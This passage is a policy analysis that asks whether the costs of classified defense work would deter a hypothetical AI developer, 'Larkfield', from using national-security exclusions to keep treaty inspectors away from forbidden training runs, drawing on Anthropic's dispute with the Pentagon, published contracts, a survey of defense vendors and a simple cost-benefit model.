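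Leading AI developers would struggle to answer no to every question. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, reported a stake in OpenAI of about 11% at the end of 2025, more than twice the ownership threshold. Anthropic raised money that year from the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore but did not announce the size of their stakes. It also said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its model Claude came from outside the United States. Usage doesn't measure revenue, and consumers provide only part of Anthropic's income, but a developer with so many users abroad could easily earn more than 30% of its revenue there.

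If DCSA decides that an owner's influence needs offsetting, it has several remedies, which get heavier as the foreign owner's power grows:

| Remedy | Typical case | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign investor cannot appoint a director | The board formally shuts the investor out of classified information and confirms this every year |
| Security control agreement | The investor can appoint a director but does not control the company | At least one government-approved American joins the board |
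| Special security agreement | The investor controls the company | Approved outside directors must outnumber the owner's, and the most sensitive secrets may need extra permission |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The investor controls the company and the government wants it kept at a distance | Approved Americans take over the owner's votes and run the company, while the owner keeps the profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as a sale |

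If a foreign investor held 11% of a company and had no right to name a director, the company would normally need only a board resolution, which costs very little. A proxy board would be a drastic step, because a foreign parent that controlled Larkfield would have to hand the company to people it could not direct in order to get one room cleared for classified work. Few owners would do that to avoid an inspection, but this requirement would not affect the best-known American developers, since none of them has a controlling foreign owner.

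Foreign customers have no shareholder votes to take away, so limiting their influence requires other remedies. Officials can ask a company to reduce or diversify its foreign income, change a contract, or separate the people doing classified work from the rest of the business. Larkfield sells in forty countries, and cutting its foreign sales would be very expensive, so it would presumably offer to separate its classified staff instead.

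Anthropic's case shows that a developer with foreign money and worldwide customers can get through the process. DCSA granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). No known public record shows how much of that time was spent reviewing foreign ties, or whether DCSA imposed any remedies for them. The 18 months is about twice as long as the figures for separate parts of the process suggest. One case can't establish what is normal, but it suggests that a frontier developer should not count on being cleared within a year.

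DCSA also continues its review after it clears a company. Contractors' representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve a change such as a new owner, and that its computer system accepts only one change at a time. AI developers raise money far more often than most defense contractors do. If Larkfield brought in one foreign fund in March and another in July, it might have to wait for DCSA to approve the first before it could report the second.

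So the review of foreign ties mostly takes time and paperwork for a developer whose foreign investors hold small stakes. It might also give Larkfield one or two directors it did not choose. Those directors would have to keep foreigners away from secrets, but they would have no particular duty to ask whether the company was breaking an AI treaty.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company with classified contracts also has to stay on good terms with the government. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its relations with the Pentagon still broke down in early 2026.

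That fall the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers that might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

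Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, canceled its contracts with the company and began to remove Claude from its systems.

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials under them decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not be able to overrule them. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also told reporters the department had been wrong to rely on a single model. Thayer (2026) made the government's argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for a think tank that supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticize the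 government and turn down its business, but he thinks a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance would violate basic rights. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also pointed out that the restrictions existed only in the contract, and that it could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its models. Anthropic believed the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety.

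The two laws led to two court cases with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She noted that officials had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Officials had also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before they called it a danger. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

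In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the government.

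Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It has reason to choose a high figure because it is suing the government, and in April the appeals court called the financial risk "relatively contained" when it refused to suspend the designation. But if the estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic lost many times what its $200 million agreement could have brought in. A supplier can lose more than its government contracts are worth because other businesses may drop a company that the Pentagon has called dangerous, or have to drop it to keep their own military work.

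CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that companies now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

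For Larkfield, the risk of the government turning against it is a real burden of classified work, and possibly a greater one than all its security spending. The risk is greatest for companies that care how the military uses their models, because the government turned against Anthropic for refusing a demand. A company that only wanted to keep inspectors out could avoid this particular dispute by agreeing to all lawful uses.

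Some of this risk exists even without classified status. The government can put pressure on an AI developer that has never done secret work, using tools such as the export rules it applied in June to restrict Anthropic's public models. Larkfield should count only the extra risk that comes from being a military supplier. Nobody has measured it, and one dispute under one administration gives little basis for an estimate.

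A company that used an exclusion to hide something could also lose that exclusion. Larkfield can't exclude its own building, so it depends on officials continuing to want inspectors kept away. By September, roughly six months after the formal designation, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. If the Pentagon dropped Larkfield as quickly, the company could lose its protection in the middle of a forbidden run, with the chips still on site and months of power records to explain. Under the US rules for nuclear inspections, past defense work can still justify an exclusion, but a department angry with Larkfield would have no reason to ask for one. Any official who knew about the run could also threaten to let the inspectors in.

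## How AI companies keep classified work separate

Most of the burdens of classified work fall only on the people, rooms and computers that handle secrets. A company can therefore limit them by keeping the secret part of its business small. Larkfield could do this in four ways, and could combine them:

| Method | What Larkfield separates | What it still has to do | Could it keep inspectors away from Larkfield's own chips? |
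|---|---|---|---|
| Classified enclave | A room, network or data center | Pay for the space and get approval for it and its computers | Yes, if officials exclude the whole building |
| Small cleared team | The people who see secrets | Get them cleared and replace those who leave | Not by itself |
| Separate subsidiary | A company with its own managers and staff | Get the subsidiary cleared and disclose who owns it | Only if the secret work is close to the chips |
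| Hosting partner | The secret work, which moves to another company's network | Supply the model and some support | No, because the secret work happens elsewhere |

A company new to classified work can probably do it most cheaply through a hosting partner, but that arrangement is also the least useful for avoiding inspectors.

### Cleared teams and subsidiaries

An enclave needs a cleared team, but a company can have its cleared team work in a government or partner's building instead of paying for its own secure room.

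Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public-sector business, said in a court declaration that Anthropic personnel go through government clearance vetting. He added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company that had used cleared staff to develop the models it intended for classified systems, according to AI Chief. He had a reason to stress this, because he was answering the government's claim that Anthropic's foreign employees were a security risk. He also may not know how competitors staff their projects. If he is right, engineers without clearances built the models that other developers supplied for classified networks.

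Larkfield's foreign researchers could help build the commercial model, and a cleared colleague could install a finished copy on a military network. The secrecy rules allow this because a model that has never been trained on classified information doesn't contain any.

Larkfield could also put its secret work in a subsidiary, Larkfield Federal, with forty employees and its own security officer. Some companies already divide themselves this way for other reasons. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) quotes an interviewee who said that many companies set up separate federal and commercial businesses just to divide their accounting systems, because the government's accounting rules are so complex.

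Larkfield would still face a review of its foreign ties if it did classified work through a subsidiary, because DCSA would ask who ultimately owned the subsidiary. But the subsidiary would separate the secret work more clearly from the rest, so a treaty could exempt only the rooms the subsidiary uses for classified contracts.

Larkfield might respond by transferring its largest data center to the subsidiary. A cleared company would then own the building, but that alone wouldn't justify an exclusion under a rule like the one for US nuclear inspections, which depends on a site's significance to national security. The transfer would work only if officials decided exclusions by who owned a data center rather than what its chips were used for.

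### How Claude reached classified networks

A partner can take over much of the burden of classified work, as happened when Anthropic's Claude was put on classified networks. In November 2024, Palantir, a data-analysis company that has mainly served government and defense customers, announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The partnership gave US defense and intelligence agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models.

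Palantir and AWS were among the few companies that already had the necessary accreditation, the Defense Information Systems Agency's Impact Level 6, which covers material up to one level below Top Secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Amazon also had its own reason to help, because it was a key investor in Anthropic (Axios, *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*, 2024). A developer without such a backer might have to accept worse terms.

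The companies divided the work like this:

1. Anthropic supplied the models.
2. AWS provided the cloud infrastructure and SageMaker, its service for running AI models.
3. Palantir hosted the models in its accredited environment and connected them to the software that officials used to work with their own data.

An AI model can use classified documents without being trained on them. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. An analyst types a question, and the software searches a library of classified documents that she is allowed to read. It passes the relevant ones to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Many systems delete the question and answer at the end of the session. If an analyst who works on Iraq asks about Chinese weapons, she learns nothing secret, because her library has no classified documents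 on them and the model was never trained on any.

Anthropic says it has no part in what happens after that. WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court in April 2026 that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on the Pentagon's classified networks. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also said it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. These statements helped Anthropic's case, but they are also what we would expect if a supplier hands over a finished model to run on someone else's closed network.

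The partnership meant Anthropic didn't have to build and run its own accredited data center, but Anthropic gave up the chance to learn from how officials used its product. Anthropic was still subject to some secrecy rules because it also obtained its own Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months.

Anthropic's classified business then grew. In April 2025 the company joined FedStart, a program in which Palantir lets other companies run software in its accredited environment. In June it announced a separate set of models for national security agencies. Only people who work in classified environments have access to these models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could handle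 Top Secret work.

If a treaty had been in force, officials could have used this arrangement to justify keeping inspectors out of the classified data centers where Claude ran, but not out of the places where Anthropic trained it.

Cloud companies, by contrast, own both classified data centers and very large commercial ones. As long as they keep the two physically separate, excluding a classified center from inspection doesn't hide a commercial one. If a cloud company began to mix the two, it would depart from normal practice, and inspectors could reasonably ask why.

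Before granting an exclusion, officials could likewise ask Larkfield why a host couldn't do its small intelligence job. Larkfield might have a good answer, such as that the hosts don't have the newest chips, but officials could ask without knowing its motives.

Larkfield could also try a forbidden training run inside a host's classified data center. The host would have to provide an enormous amount of computing power, and its staff would probably notice what Larkfield was using it for. Getting enough advanced chips into classified centers has also been difficult. A run in Larkfield's own building would involve fewer outsiders.

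### Who supplies classified systems and what they earn

Anthropic was the first frontier developer whose models US officials could use on classified networks, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). Its competitors soon followed. Albon reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025) that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security work.

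These contracts were for prototypes. The companies' models would run on platforms such as Advana and the Maven Smart System, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to 'Support US Warfighters'*. As with Claude in 2024, the developers would put their models on systems that the military or its contractors ran.

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend the work to classified networks. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which led to the dispute described earlier. OpenAI reportedly finalized a deal on February 27, and Google and xAI also reached agreements, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

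In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their technology on its classified networks. DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source models. Reflection's inclusion shows that a supplier may need little secrecy for its main product, since a company can publish a model for anyone to download and still supply the military's classified systems.

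No developer is known to publish its earnings from classified work. The $200 million is the most each company could receive under its 2025 contract, and OpenAI's contract runs for two years. If Larkfield earned the full amount under a contract like OpenAI's, it would receive $100 million a year, or 1% of its $10 billion in revenue. That would easily pay for a secure room, but it would not make up for withdrawing the main model from the market.

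Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue might be at risk from Defense Department work alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic was suing the government when it made this projection, which didn't separate classified from unclassified work. Rao thought the government's actions could cost the whole business several billion dollars that year, so by Anthropic's own account, most of the money at stake came from other customers.

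Other companies make money by preparing commercial models for use with secret data. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of one such company, Ask Sage, told German that the market was probably worth $2 billion. He had an interest in a high figure, but the defense analytics company BigBear.ai bought Ask Sage for $250 million, and 14,000 government teams subscribe to its service. A developer that wants to sell to agencies that handle secret data can therefore rely on specialists for much of the work.

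### What the published contracts show

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's contract documents with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, and published its findings in September 2026. Officials had heavily redacted many of the pages. The documents reveal more about the exchange of information and staff than about security.

Under all four agreements from 2025, the companies and the Pentagon share information with each other. The companies could receive datasets for testing their models on military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. They agreed to brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed and how the technology was likely to develop, and to forecast the risks of future models. Google was also to report on how America's adversaries used AI, and some of these briefings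 would be classified.

A company would need some cleared employees to attend secret briefings, even if it never kept a classified document on its own premises. A few could be enough, and everyone else could work as before. Those few would have to be careful about what they told their colleagues, since a product plan based on a classified briefing could reveal secrets.

The exchange also gives the companies influence over the Pentagon. They agreed to comment on its AI strategy, and their engineers and policy experts would join its staff in simulated crises. A developer might value this more than the fee, especially if it expects the government to regulate AI. The contracts show that the companies gained access to officials, but not how much this affected their decision to sign.

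OpenAI's contract has the clearest terms on staffing. Under an amendment dated February 27, 2026, OpenAI will embed engineers with the military to help government employees set up and use its system. The engineers can be sent to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. This puts much of the secret work on military premises, so officials would have little reason to exclude OpenAI's own buildings from an inspection.

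The documents contain much less about security. Officials blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract, along with descriptions of work added to the agreements after 2025. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks. The Intercept reports no figures for how many employees each company had to clear, and no terms on who paid for secure rooms. The contracts therefore help show how companies divide the work, but not how much it costs them to do so.

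A military model might refuse fewer requests than the public one, though the document that suggests this is disputed. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that it included a clause asking OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the signed contract does not include it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this a few hours later.

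The Pentagon at least considered asking for a special version, whatever the final contract says. If officials classified that version, inspectors could learn only a limited amount about it from the public model and would still need a way to check how much computing it had used.

### Companies that stayed away

Large developers can afford to keep their classified work separate, but smaller companies have found it much harder to enter government business. Bowne, a US military lawyer, studied this problem in a doctoral thesis submitted in February 2023, before the Pentagon began buying frontier language models on a large scale.

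Bowne used business databases to find 370 American companies whose AI products might be useful to the military. He invited all of them to take a 73-question online survey, and 111 completed it. Most respondents were senior executives or sales directors. About 84% of the companies counted as small businesses under federal contracting rules, and 23% had never performed a Defense Department contract.

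He then interviewed 15 of the participants, chosen to cover a range of company sizes, locations and experience with the department. He wanted the interviews to explain the survey answers, so he let the executives raise their own concerns instead of keeping to a fixed list.

Bowne warns that the results describe only the companies that took part, because they volunteered and nobody knows how many such companies exist. He also told participants that he worked for the Defense Department, so some may have been more polite about the department.

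About 76% of them had a good or very good opinion of the department as a customer. But about 79% agreed at least somewhat that a defense contract cost more to perform than a commercial one, and 90% disagreed that the market was easy to enter.

In Bowne's survey, 43 of the 104 companies that answered (41%) said that lacking a personnel or facility clearance influenced their decisions not to work with the department. More cited the length of the process (68%) and its complexity (60%), while only 23% said the work was too costly. In a separate question, 36 of 100 companies said that a clearance requirement would prevent them from taking a contract. More than half said the same about giving the government unlimited rights to their data or software, or waiting over six months for funding.

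These answers are the best available evidence that secrecy rules keep some AI companies away, but they only partly support the deterrence argument. A company that lacks a clearance may want one and be unable to get it, rather than having decided that the burdens weren't worth it. The question about what would prevent a contract comes closer to measuring deterrence, and 64 of the 100 companies didn't choose clearances when answering it. The survey combined personnel and facility clearances in one answer, so it can't show which was the greater obstacle.

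In the interviews, the executives complained mainly about slow decisions, complicated rules, costs and military jargon. Two of their companies had given up on defense work rather than hire specialists in defense contracts. One director said that getting a system approved for the Pentagon's networks was slow and expensive, and that companies that had overcome such barriers then wanted to keep them in place against new competitors. If that is common, a company that already has its approvals may see the burdens of classified work as an advantage.

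Bowne also asked companies why they worked with the department. Of the 107 that answered, 71% chose the chance to contribute to national security, 70% patriotism, 59% funding and 57% profitability. Avoiding inspection was not among the choices, and there were no international AI inspectors at the time. Bowne's survey and the later contracts show that companies will accept limited classified work for money, influence and a sense of purpose, but not whether they would also seek it to keep inspectors out.

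Some written comments show which burdens drove companies away. One respondent named two conditions that would rule out a contract: clearances for all personnel, and a requirement to do all the work in a SCIF, a secure facility for intelligence material. A company can now avoid both if a host runs its model and a few cleared employees deal with the customer. Larkfield could put a secret project next to its commercial chips by accepting only the second condition, and only for a dozen people.

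## When the burdens outweigh the gain from avoiding inspection

Even a dozen clearances and one secure room cost money, so Larkfield would accept them only if keeping inspectors out were worth more. It would avoid inspections, which take up staff time and might expose trade secrets, and it might also escape the treaty's limits on what it can build. Records from other treaties suggest that inspections cost companies little. Escaping a limit on AI could be worth far more, but there are no comparable records of its value.

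### What inspections cost companies

The most useful records come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. Inspections of American companies began in May 2000. In *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, Brock (2000) reported for GAO that the first seven companies inspected put their costs at between $6,000 and $107,000. GAO could not audit these figures, and the companies counted different things. One included the cost of briefing its executives afterwards, and another included the business it lost by stopping production for safety during the visit.

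Those early inspections covered the more dangerous chemicals, and the average cost is now lower. A 2025 Commerce Department filing, *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, gives an average of $11,928 for each of 21 inspected facilities, including preparation and paperwork. That may be too low, because the filing also allows 577 hours of work per inspection, which alone would cost about $32,600 at its hourly rate of $56.52.

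Few companies seem to make a special effort to avoid these visits. A plant that expects to make no more than 200 tons of certain ordinary chemicals in a year can file a form that exempts it from inspection for the first 90 days of the following year. Commerce received six of these forms, compared with 492 other declarations for the same class of chemicals. This is only weak evidence, because the figures don't show how many plants qualified.

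Nuclear inspections look cheap for companies too. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Cost of Implementing the Additional Protocol* (2004) called the cost to nuclear facilities "minimal" because they already kept the necessary records and had experience of similar visits. The government expected to spend much more on protecting secrets. A security assessment before a possible inspection would cost the Energy Department about $220,000 per site, twice the highest figure any of the seven chemical companies reported.

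AI inspections could be more demanding. Baker and colleagues suggest putting cameras inside data centers and checking building designs for hidden rooms, though most data centers already have cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but the groups can't efficiently train a model together. That would burden Larkfield far more than a visit, because the company could no longer use those chips for large training runs.

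Inspections could also be lighter than this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes visiting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring.

Suppose inspectors visited Larkfield fifty times a year for four years, and each visit cost twice the highest figure in Brock's testimony, to allow for inflation. The total would be about $43 million, or 0.1% of Larkfield's revenue over that time. No large developer would reorganize its business to save such a small share of its revenue.

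### The risk to trade secrets

Trade secrets are a better reason to avoid inspectors. The chemical companies also worried about their secrets, but told GAO that they had managed to protect them. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a room inspectors would not enter. Others covered the labels on pipes, hid manuals, or prepared summaries so inspectors didn't need to see raw production data. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job, and government escorts stay with them throughout each visit.

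Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access*, nuclear inspections can't extend to pricing, personnel or research data unless the agreement with the IAEA requires it.

These protections would work less well for AI. A chemical company can cover a pipe that has nothing to do with the inspection, but Larkfield couldn't cover its training code if the inspectors had come to read it. If inspections carried a one in ten chance of a leak that cost Larkfield $5 billion, keeping inspectors away from the code would be worth $500 million, more than ten times the cost of all those visits. These figures are invented. The chemical industry's experience also suggests that companies may overestimate the danger beforehand.

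States could reduce this motive for secrecy without making classified work harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a data center that all sides trust, where inspectors could re-run parts of a declared computation without taking the code away. No such center exists yet. If states built one, honest companies would have less reason to ask for an exclusion from inspection, and officials less reason to grant it.

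American importers are a rare example of companies that spent more on security and then faced fewer inspections. FreightWaves' *Many companies claim C-TPAT security program generates ROI* reports preliminary survey results for members of a voluntary customs program. They spent an average of $54,000 a year on supply-chain security, up from about $25,000 in the last full year before they joined. Inspections decreased for 39% of those members.

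The comparison with AI is loose. Customs officials wanted importers to improve their security in exchange for fewer inspections, because better security served the same purpose as opening containers. Larkfield's locked room would not help show that its training runs were legal. The importers may also have had other reasons to join, but they did accept modest security costs in a program that offered some of them fewer inspections.

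### What escaping the limits could be worth

Daley's milder agreement would impose few limits for Larkfield to escape. But under a ban like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, a company that secretly kept training could pull ahead of every competitor that had stopped.

The value of that lead depends on how Larkfield can use a model it cannot openly sell, for example in research or to train a smaller model for sale. It also depends on whether competitors obey the ban. If they all obey, Larkfield's lead grows for as long as the ban lasts. If they all cheat, Larkfield gains no lead by cheating, but it would fall behind by obeying. It has a reason to cheat in both cases, and a company that would have preferred to obey might cheat just because it suspects that others are cheating.

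### Comparing the gain with the burdens

A simple model helps to compare these gains with the burdens of secrecy. Assume that an agency is willing to sponsor Larkfield and that officials grant the exclusion it wants. Larkfield then seeks classified status if

sG > F + mL

where:

- G is what Larkfield would gain if inspectors could see none of its activity;
- s is the share of its activity that the exclusion hides;
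- F is the fixed cost of security, such as the secure room and the security staff;
- L is what Larkfield would lose, mainly in sales and foreign staff, if its whole business came under the secrecy rules;
- m is the share of its business that does come under those rules.

The figures below are invented and cover four years. F is $0.05 billion, which would pay for security at more than 30 average cleared facilities. L is $20 billion, or four years of the $5 billion annual loss in the earlier example of a classified main model. G is $2 billion under a treaty that mainly requires disclosure, and $30 billion under a ban on large training runs.

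| G | Share hidden (s) | Share under secrecy rules (m) | Gain (sG) | Cost (F + mL) | Does Larkfield apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | 100% | 100% | $2bn | $20.05bn | No |
| $2bn | 100% | 2% | $2bn | $0.45bn | Yes |
| $2bn | 2% | 2% | $0.04bn | $0.45bn | No |
| $30bn | 100% | 100% | $30bn | $20.05bn | Yes |

When avoiding inspection is worth $2 billion, Larkfield would apply only if it could hide everything while putting 2% of its business under the secrecy rules. It would not classify its whole business for that sum, or set up a secret project that hid only that project.

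Suppose a treaty forced s to equal m, so that a company could hide only the work it had put under the full secrecy rules. The condition becomes m(G − L) > F. If G is no more than L, the left side is zero or negative, and Larkfield never applies, however cheap the secure room is. If G is greater than L, the burdens may not stop Larkfield from applying, even under this rule. With a gain of $30 billion, it would apply for any exclusion that covered more than 0.5% of its business.

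Without such a rule, the result depends mostly on how much of a company's activity an exclusion hides compared with how much of its business the exclusion burdens. If the secrecy rules cover 2% of Larkfield's business and G is $2 billion, the company breaks even when the exclusion hides 22.5% of its activity.

The model probably overstates the cost of a small secret project. In the model, putting 2% of the business under the rules costs 2% of L, or $400 million. Yet Anthropic did classified work for the Pentagon when its agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million. It may have hoped for bigger contracts later, or for influence. But a company can choose the 2% of its business that secrecy would hurt least, and then the cost could be close to F alone.

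A ban would raise G and also reduce L, because Larkfield couldn't openly sell a banned model anyway. Suppose sales of the banned model account for $15 billion of the $20 billion. Larkfield would put its whole business under the secrecy rules for any gain above $5.05 billion. The burdens would therefore deter companies least under a ban, the treaty that would give them the most reason to cheat.

### Companies that already do classified work

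In the model, a company with a classified contract has already incurred F and its current mL, so it considers only what a wider exclusion would add.

Suppose Larkfield has a locked room that hides 2% of its activity from inspectors, and officials agree to exclude the other 98% from inspection too. Larkfield gains another 98% of G, or $1.96 billion in the disclosure case. Its costs rise only if more of its business has to come under the secrecy rules. If the share under those rules (m) had to rise as much as the share hidden from inspectors (s), the extension would cost $19.6 billion, and Larkfield wouldn't ask for it.

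Most leading AI developers are only partway to this position, because their models have largely run on other organizations' classified systems. They would still need a room approved for classified work next to their own chips, and the wait for accreditation may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Once a developer has the room, the burdens of secrecy would do little to discourage it from asking for a wider exclusion from inspection.

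### Whether the burdens sort honest companies from abusers

A burden can separate honest applicants from dishonest ones if it is heavier for the dishonest ones. The economist Michael Spence explained why in *Job Market Signaling*, a 1973 paper about employers who can't tell which applicants are productive. In his example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive one is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker half as much.

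Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, and so doesn't get the education. The more productive worker spends 0.75 to earn the same extra 1, and so does get it. Employers can then tell the two apart. If education cost both workers the same, they would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it.

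Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser applied similar reasoning to welfare programs in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). A government can make applicants wait in line or complete tedious paperwork. This wastes people's time, but if those who don't need the help value their time more highly, they are more likely to give up, and more of the money will reach those who need it.

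The burdens of classified work mostly don't outweigh the gain from avoiding inspection. An honest contractor needs as many cleared people and secure rooms as its job requires, while a company that wants an excuse to avoid inspection can look for the smallest classified job that provides one. That company may therefore spend less than the honest contractor, and it benefits from avoiding inspection in addition to whatever it earns from the contract.

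The fixed costs deter small companies more than large ones, whatever their motives. Spending $50 million would hardly affect Larkfield, but it could ruin a start-up with an honest reason to do secret work. Most of the companies in Bowne's survey were small, and clearance requirements put off many of them. The review of foreign ties screens companies by ownership, which reveals little about why they want the clearance.

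Some other burdens would fall harder on companies that abuse secrecy. A treaty could require every chip inside an excluded area to work only for the government. An honest intelligence project would lose nothing, because its chips already work only for the government, but Larkfield would lose the commercial use of every chip it hid. A treaty could also require a clearance for everyone who works in an excluded building. This would not affect a project with twelve cleared people in a separate building, but if Larkfield had its whole main data center excluded, it would have to keep its foreign engineers out.

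Both rules would make m rise with s, but current secrecy rules impose neither on a building just because it contains a cleared room. An audit of what the excluded chips compute would also help separate honest companies from those avoiding inspection, since an honest company would have little to fear beyond inconvenience. The excluding government would have to trust the auditors with its secrets, so an audit would be harder to arrange between rivals than a rule about who may use the chips.

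### How wide an exclusion is

The wording of the US nuclear exclusion would let officials keep inspectors out of much more than a single locked room. The Defense Department's instruction *Application of the National Security Exclusion* (2019) requires its officials to try managed access first, which means arranging a visit so that inspectors don't see anything sensitive. If that won't work, they apply the exclusion, which covers places of direct national security significance that the department owns, leases, funds or uses. It also covers a neighboring or associated facility if inspecting it could give inspectors access to a defense site.

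Officials must also exclude a facility from inspection when they are unsure. If they lack information they need to decide, they keep inspectors out until they have it, and they do the same if a treaty deadline arrives before they have settled a disagreement. The program manager has to justify an exclusion only to other American officials. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) points out that the United States doesn't owe the IAEA or other countries an explanation.

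The instruction's definitions also cover unclassified information and activities related to national security. If an AI treaty copied them, Larkfield might not need classified status. It could take an unclassified contract to test military software in its main data center, and officials could decide that the work was significant enough to keep inspectors out. F and m would then be close to zero, so the burdens of classified work would not deter companies.

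Officials may use the exclusion more narrowly than its wording allows. When CBO made its estimate, five years before the agreement took effect, the Defense Department planned to exclude all of its own sites. But it expected to assess some of the other sites that might do defense work, rather than exclude them automatically. There could be more than 500 of these other sites. CBO assumed 25 to 50 assessments a year, so assessing 500 sites would take 10 to 20 years. Under a rule that excludes sites when information is missing, a company could benefit from waiting to be assessed.

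To see how much the width matters, suppose that Larkfield's first data center has a main hall with 60% of the company's computing and an annex with another 15%. Its second data center has the other 25%. The locked room is in the main hall and accounts for 2% of the computing. Putting that room under the secrecy rules costs $0.45 billion, however much officials exclude:

| What officials exclude | Share hidden (s) | Gain if G is $2bn | Gain if G is $30bn |
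|---|---|---|---|
| The room | 2% | $0.04bn | $0.6bn |
| The main hall | 60% | $1.2bn | $18bn |
| The whole first data center | 75% | $1.5bn | $22.5bn |
| The whole company | 100% | $2bn | $30bn |

If the gain is $2 billion, classified work is worth its burdens to Larkfield when inspectors are excluded from the main hall, but not when they are excluded only from the room. If the gain is $30 billion, it appears worthwhile even when only the room is excluded. That result may be misleading, because a forbidden training run needs a minimum number of chips. If the room's 2% of Larkfield's chips are too few, hiding them is worth nothing.

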